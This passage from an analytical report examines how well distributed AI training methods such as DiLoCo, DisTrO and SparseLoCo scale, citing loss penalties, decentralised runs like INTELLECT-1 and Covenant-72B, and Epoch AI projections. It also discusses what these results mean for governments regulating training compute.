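Part of the dispute is about whether DiLoCo can train the largest models without losing quality. Douillard expects no barrier. Clark asked in 2023 whether the largest models would come out slightly worse when trained this way, and that question is still open. Transformer takes the companies' continued push for giant data centres as a sign that spreading out training makes it substantially less efficient. That evidence is indirect, since a company might also prefer one site because it is simpler to run. The answer matters more for outsiders than for Google, which has enough compute to tolerate some waste.

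Even a perfect version of DiLoCo would not give anyone more chips. Clark's federations would need many organisations that have large numbers of chips and are willing to pool them. Heim and Pilz's count of a dozen owners suggests that few such organisations exist outside the companies that governments already know about, and Covenant's 160 chips are only weak evidence against this. Heim and Pilz's case would weaken if chip ownership spread, or if training became so efficient that a dangerous model needed far fewer chips.

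The remaining disagreement is about what rules should measure. Heim and Pilz would monitor owners, purchases and cloud customers, which is still possible when training is distributed. The restrictions in *The Closing Window* depend more on the size of individual clusters, so they would have to tighten as distributed training improved. Hyperdimensional would use compute thresholds only temporarily and have governments prepare for a technology they do not control.

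## How far the method scales and who could use it at the frontier

Clark ended his November 2023 discussion of DiLoCo with five technical questions:

- Does the method work for models with more than a billion parameters?
- Do the largest models end up with a higher loss than they would on one dense network?
- Can the clusters have different amounts of compute?
- Can they use different types of chip, within a cluster as well as between clusters?
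- What is the penalty for adding more clusters?

Three of these now have fairly clear answers. Google has used DiLoCo and its successors to train models with 10 and 12 billion parameters, and outside groups have trained larger ones. Clusters can run at different speeds, as the asynchronous method and Decoupled DiLoCo showed. They can also use different types of chip. Google combined TPU v6e and v5p chips in some runs, according to NeuronFeed's *google deepmind unveils decoupled diloco for distributed ai training*. Mixing chips inside one cluster is a separate problem, which *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses without DiLoCo. It describes two ways to pass data between the two makers' chips, one through CPUs and a faster one directly between GPUs.

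The loss penalty and the cost of extra clusters are harder to pin down, and they turn out to be closely related.

### The loss penalty and the cost of extra workers

The most careful evidence comes from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper that Douillard co-wrote. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers. DiLoCo workers exchanged data every 30 steps. For each combination, the team searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, split among the workers.

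This is a harder test for DiLoCo than the main 2023 experiment because data parallelism could use its best batch size, whereas the 2023 data-parallel run had to use a batch eight times the standard size. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to data parallelism, so a minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
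| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of workers but shrinks as model size increases up to 2.4 billion parameters. Larger models also lost less performance when the workers exchanged data less often.

DiLoCo with one worker has nothing to merge, so its small advantage over data parallelism must come from the outer momentum. Because of that advantage, comparing multi-worker DiLoCo with data parallelism understates how much performance is lost by splitting up the work. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with four workers is 0.3% behind data parallelism but 0.5% behind DiLoCo with one worker.

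For the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, the team predicted the best settings from the smaller models instead of searching for them. Charles and colleagues regard the results as confirming their scaling laws, but the match is good only with two workers and is worse with four. The fitted curves for data parallelism and four-worker DiLoCo cross at roughly 4 billion parameters, so DiLoCo should have been ahead at 10 billion, but it was still slightly behind. The difference is tiny and may come from imperfect settings, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the penalty vanishes in models a hundred times larger.

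Differences of 1% or 2% in loss sound negligible, but loss falls very slowly as compute increases, so even a small gap is expensive to close. Epoch AI reads these results as showing that going from 1 worker to 8 is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. A formula that the team fitted to all its DiLoCo runs gives a similar answer:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Here N is the number of parameters and M is the number of workers. Using eight workers multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. A model would need about 1.28 times as many parameters to offset this. Since the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute would rise by a factor of 1.28², or about 1.6.

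Epoch AI then extends its figure to 10,000 workers. Each eightfold increase in workers multiplies the required compute by 1.5, so 10,000 workers would need about 6 times the compute of centralised training for the same quality (log₈ 10,000 ≈ 4.43, and 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6). The fitted formula would give nearly 9 times. Both numbers are extrapolations from data that stop at eight workers, and the true multiple could be quite different. In the 2023 experiments, 64 workers did no better than 16, which is also consistent with efficiency falling as workers are added.

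DiLoCo therefore suits a few large workers better than many small ones. A company that links two or four campuses would lose almost nothing, at least at the sizes tested so far, while a network of thousands of small contributors would lose the most.

### Runs outside Google

Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, began by checking Google's results. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) repeated the 150-million-parameter experiment from scratch. DiLoCo with eight workers reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same compute. But it caught up only at the end, and in a run half as long, eight workers produced a much worse model than data parallelism did.

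DiLoCo was less successful on a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four workers. Data parallelism reached 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with an exchange every 125 steps and 11.14 with one every 500. The team suspected that the run had too few steps, and so too few merges, for the longer interval to work well.

The same team then placed four workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, with connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The workers trained for about 67 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for about 5 minutes, so the exchanges took 6.9% of the total time.

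In a much larger test, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days (*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Thirty contributors supplied the hardware, and at most 112 Nvidia H100 chips ran at once. Workers exchanged data every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which cut traffic by a factor of 400.

The table shows what distance cost them. Chip utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that goes into training the model.

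| Location of workers | Typical exchange | Time spent computing | Chip utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange (baseline) | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Even the global run kept most of its speed, although it didn't use Streaming DiLoCo's overlapping exchanges. But when 4 of 12 workers disappeared at once, the team had to restart it from a saved copy.

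The model's quality is harder to judge. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU, between Meta's original LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters (35.1) and 13 billion (46.9), which were trained on a similar number of tokens. Nobody trained the same model on the same data with standard data parallelism, so we can't tell from these scores how much DiLoCo itself reduced its quality.

### Sending less at every step

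Nous Research's DisTrO sends a very small update at every step, whereas DiLoCo sends full updates infrequently. In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), the company trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 32 chips. The data each chip received per step fell from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes, a factor of 857. The final loss was slightly lower than with ordinary training (2.373 against 2.449), but the run took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. The report did not describe the algorithm, and Peng and colleagues admitted they did not fully understand why it worked so well.

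Nous's DeMo optimiser illustrates how such compression can work. It sends the largest changes first and lets small ones accumulate until they are big enough to matter, according to Epoch AI.

Workers that exchange data at every step have less time to drift apart than DiLoCo workers, but they depend on the network constantly, whereas a DiLoCo worker can be out of contact for an hour. Peng and colleagues estimated that each step's exchange would take about 7 seconds on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

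*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, which combines the two approaches by having workers exchange data rarely and compress what they send. Covenant AI used it to train Covenant-72B. Each worker trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and kept the remainder to add to later rounds (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block of 4,096 numbers shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Combined with the 30-step interval, this cuts traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full gradients at every step.

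Covenant AI let anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips join, so it also had to guard against useless or hostile contributions. A validator program tested whether a participant's update lowered the model's loss on small samples of text. It penalised updates that lowered the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, because this suggested that the participant might be copying someone else's work. The run was not fully peer-to-peer, since participants passed their updates through storage run by Cloudflare. An authority could in principle have intervened there.

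After 1.1 trillion tokens, Covenant-72B performed about as well as K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in a conventional cluster. It did better on MMLU (67.1 against 65.5) and worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 82.9). The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison could easily hide a moderate penalty from the training method.

Lidin and colleagues also tested a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous's Consilience run, which used DeMo. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, the model scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. Differences in data could again explain the low score, but the result is not evidence that DeMo works at this size.

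DiLoCoX has the largest parameter count, 107 billion, but the weakest evidence. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split the model's layers among machines so that no single machine had to hold the whole model. They used 160 chips and imitated a slow network by limiting the links to 1 gigabit per second. The run lasted only 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. DiLoCoX reached a loss of 4.20, against 3.90 for synchronous training. That difference corresponds to a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. Most of the gap came from compression, since the loss was 4.02 without it.

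DiLoCoX's headline speed-up of 357 times is relative to synchronous training, which processed only 10.4 tokens per second over the same slow links. At DiLoCoX's 3,728 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would take more than eight years. The experiment shows that the software can handle a model of this size, but not that anyone has trained a useful one this way.

### Does the damage appear later?

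Most of these comparisons use models straight after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A hidden flaw might show up only in the next stage, when developers fine-tune the model on conversations and tasks.

Acker, Becker and colleagues report such a flaw in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). They used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, to train a 550-million-parameter model with eight workers and H = 100. After fine-tuning, the model scored 24.7% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the data-parallel version scored 33.0%. It also did worse on school mathematics and programming, though both versions were very weak at these. Switching to data parallelism after pre-training did not help (24.5%). They concluded that the workers' internal representations had drifted apart in a way later training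 could not repair.

A simpler possible explanation for much of what Acker and colleagues saw is a poorly tuned run. Their DiLoCo model already had a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher after pre-training, while the gap in the scaling-law experiments was only 0.045 for the same model size and number of workers. They exchanged data less often, used different optimisers within each worker and took several settings from earlier work. They accept that the effect may shrink in larger models, but expect it to remain noticeable.

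INTELLECT-1, which also used H = 100, is a counterexample. Fine-tuning raised its MMLU score from 37.5 to 49.9 and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 8.1 to 38.6. Its final GSM8K score is slightly above that of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Prime Intellect used a much larger Llama model to help with the fine-tuning, so the result does not rule out a penalty, but it does show that a model trained with DiLoCo can respond well to fine-tuning.

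Google's own comparisons are even closer, in the Gemma runs and in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, where Douillard and colleagues usually found a slight advantage for data parallelism. Overall, DiLoCo seems likely to cause a small loss of quality, especially with many workers, but the collapse in the nanochat study looks unusual.

### How far decentralised runs are from the frontier

If the method mostly works, the remaining obstacle for outsiders is getting enough chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs.

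At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year, so closing a 1,000-fold gap would take log₄ 1,000, or about 5 years, until the end of 2030. Epoch estimates five and a half years. If the sixfold penalty for 10,000 workers also applies, matching the frontier in quality would take about 1.3 years more.

Epoch doubts that growth can continue for that long. It is more concerned about whether developers can gather the hardware than about bandwidth, for which they have many untried combinations of compression and overlap. It estimates from two precedents that decentralised networks could grow by another 30 to 3,000 times. The first is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak, it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The second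 is Bitcoin's network, which represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a frontier training run in 2025.

The Bitcoin comparison is optimistic, because Bitcoin's participants directly earn a currency they can sell, while the organisers of an AI training run have to find another source of income or persuade people to value their tokens. Frontier companies are also unlikely to join, since they can afford more efficient data centres of their own.

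Covenant-72B, a more recent run, suggests slower growth. It used roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, which finished some 16 months before the Covenant paper appeared. That is about a fivefold increase per year, no faster than training compute is growing at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change it, but if growth stayed at that rate, decentralised training would never catch up.

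Decentralised training could still matter below the frontier. Epoch expects more efficient chips and algorithms to keep decentralised models from falling very far behind, and points out that these models limit what a government can regulate through large data centres.

### Large companies can link their sites without DiLoCo

The largest developers do not need DiLoCo to train across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated fibre would connect the sites, which would exchange full gradients at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism.

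This works because very large runs use very large batches. Epoch considers a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on batches of about 1.1 billion tokens. Even 3.7 million chips would take nearly 5 seconds to process one batch, so an exchange lasting a quarter of a second would slow training by at most 5%. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, which leaves almost all of that quarter second for sending data.

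The links would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Because the sites synchronise at every step, splitting the training between them does not increase the model's loss.

Companies have already taken smaller steps in this direction. Google used data parallelism to divide the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the approach with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Nvidia's chief executive calls this kind of growth "scale-across", according to *multicluster training*. By November 2026, Google and the network equipment makers Cisco and Marvell were pursuing it too, because clusters of more than 100,000 chips were outgrowing the power and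 cooling of single data centres (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*).

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one campus when they can get enough power for it. Long links between sites add points of failure and engineering work, and a new fibre route needs permits from several states. A single site can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication. Epoch expects companies to spread out mainly above 10 gigawatts, using sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

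DiLoCo would still save these companies money and reduce interruptions, but their ability to train across several sites does not depend on it. If they choose the fibre design, they will leave the construction evidence that Heim and Pilz want governments to look for.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which a program then scores. Training chips update the parameters afterwards. A machine that generates attempts needs a copy of the model but doesn't compute gradients, so it can work independently of the others and send back its text.

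The copies do not have to be fully up to date either. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating text with a version of the model that is often 2 to 5 steps old while the next one downloads, so data transfer need not delay the work.

INTELLECT-2 used this arrangement with more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI. The developers also discarded groups of attempts that the model couldn't learn from, such as those in which every attempt earned the same score. They so needed more attempts for each update, and the machines generating them used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training. About a fifth of the compute therefore went to training, which needed the kind of coordination that DiLoCo was designed to reduce.

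The more of a model's development takes this form, the less it depends on one large site. But distributed runs are still more trouble than centralised ones, even for a company that specialises in them. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning project, on a centralised cluster.
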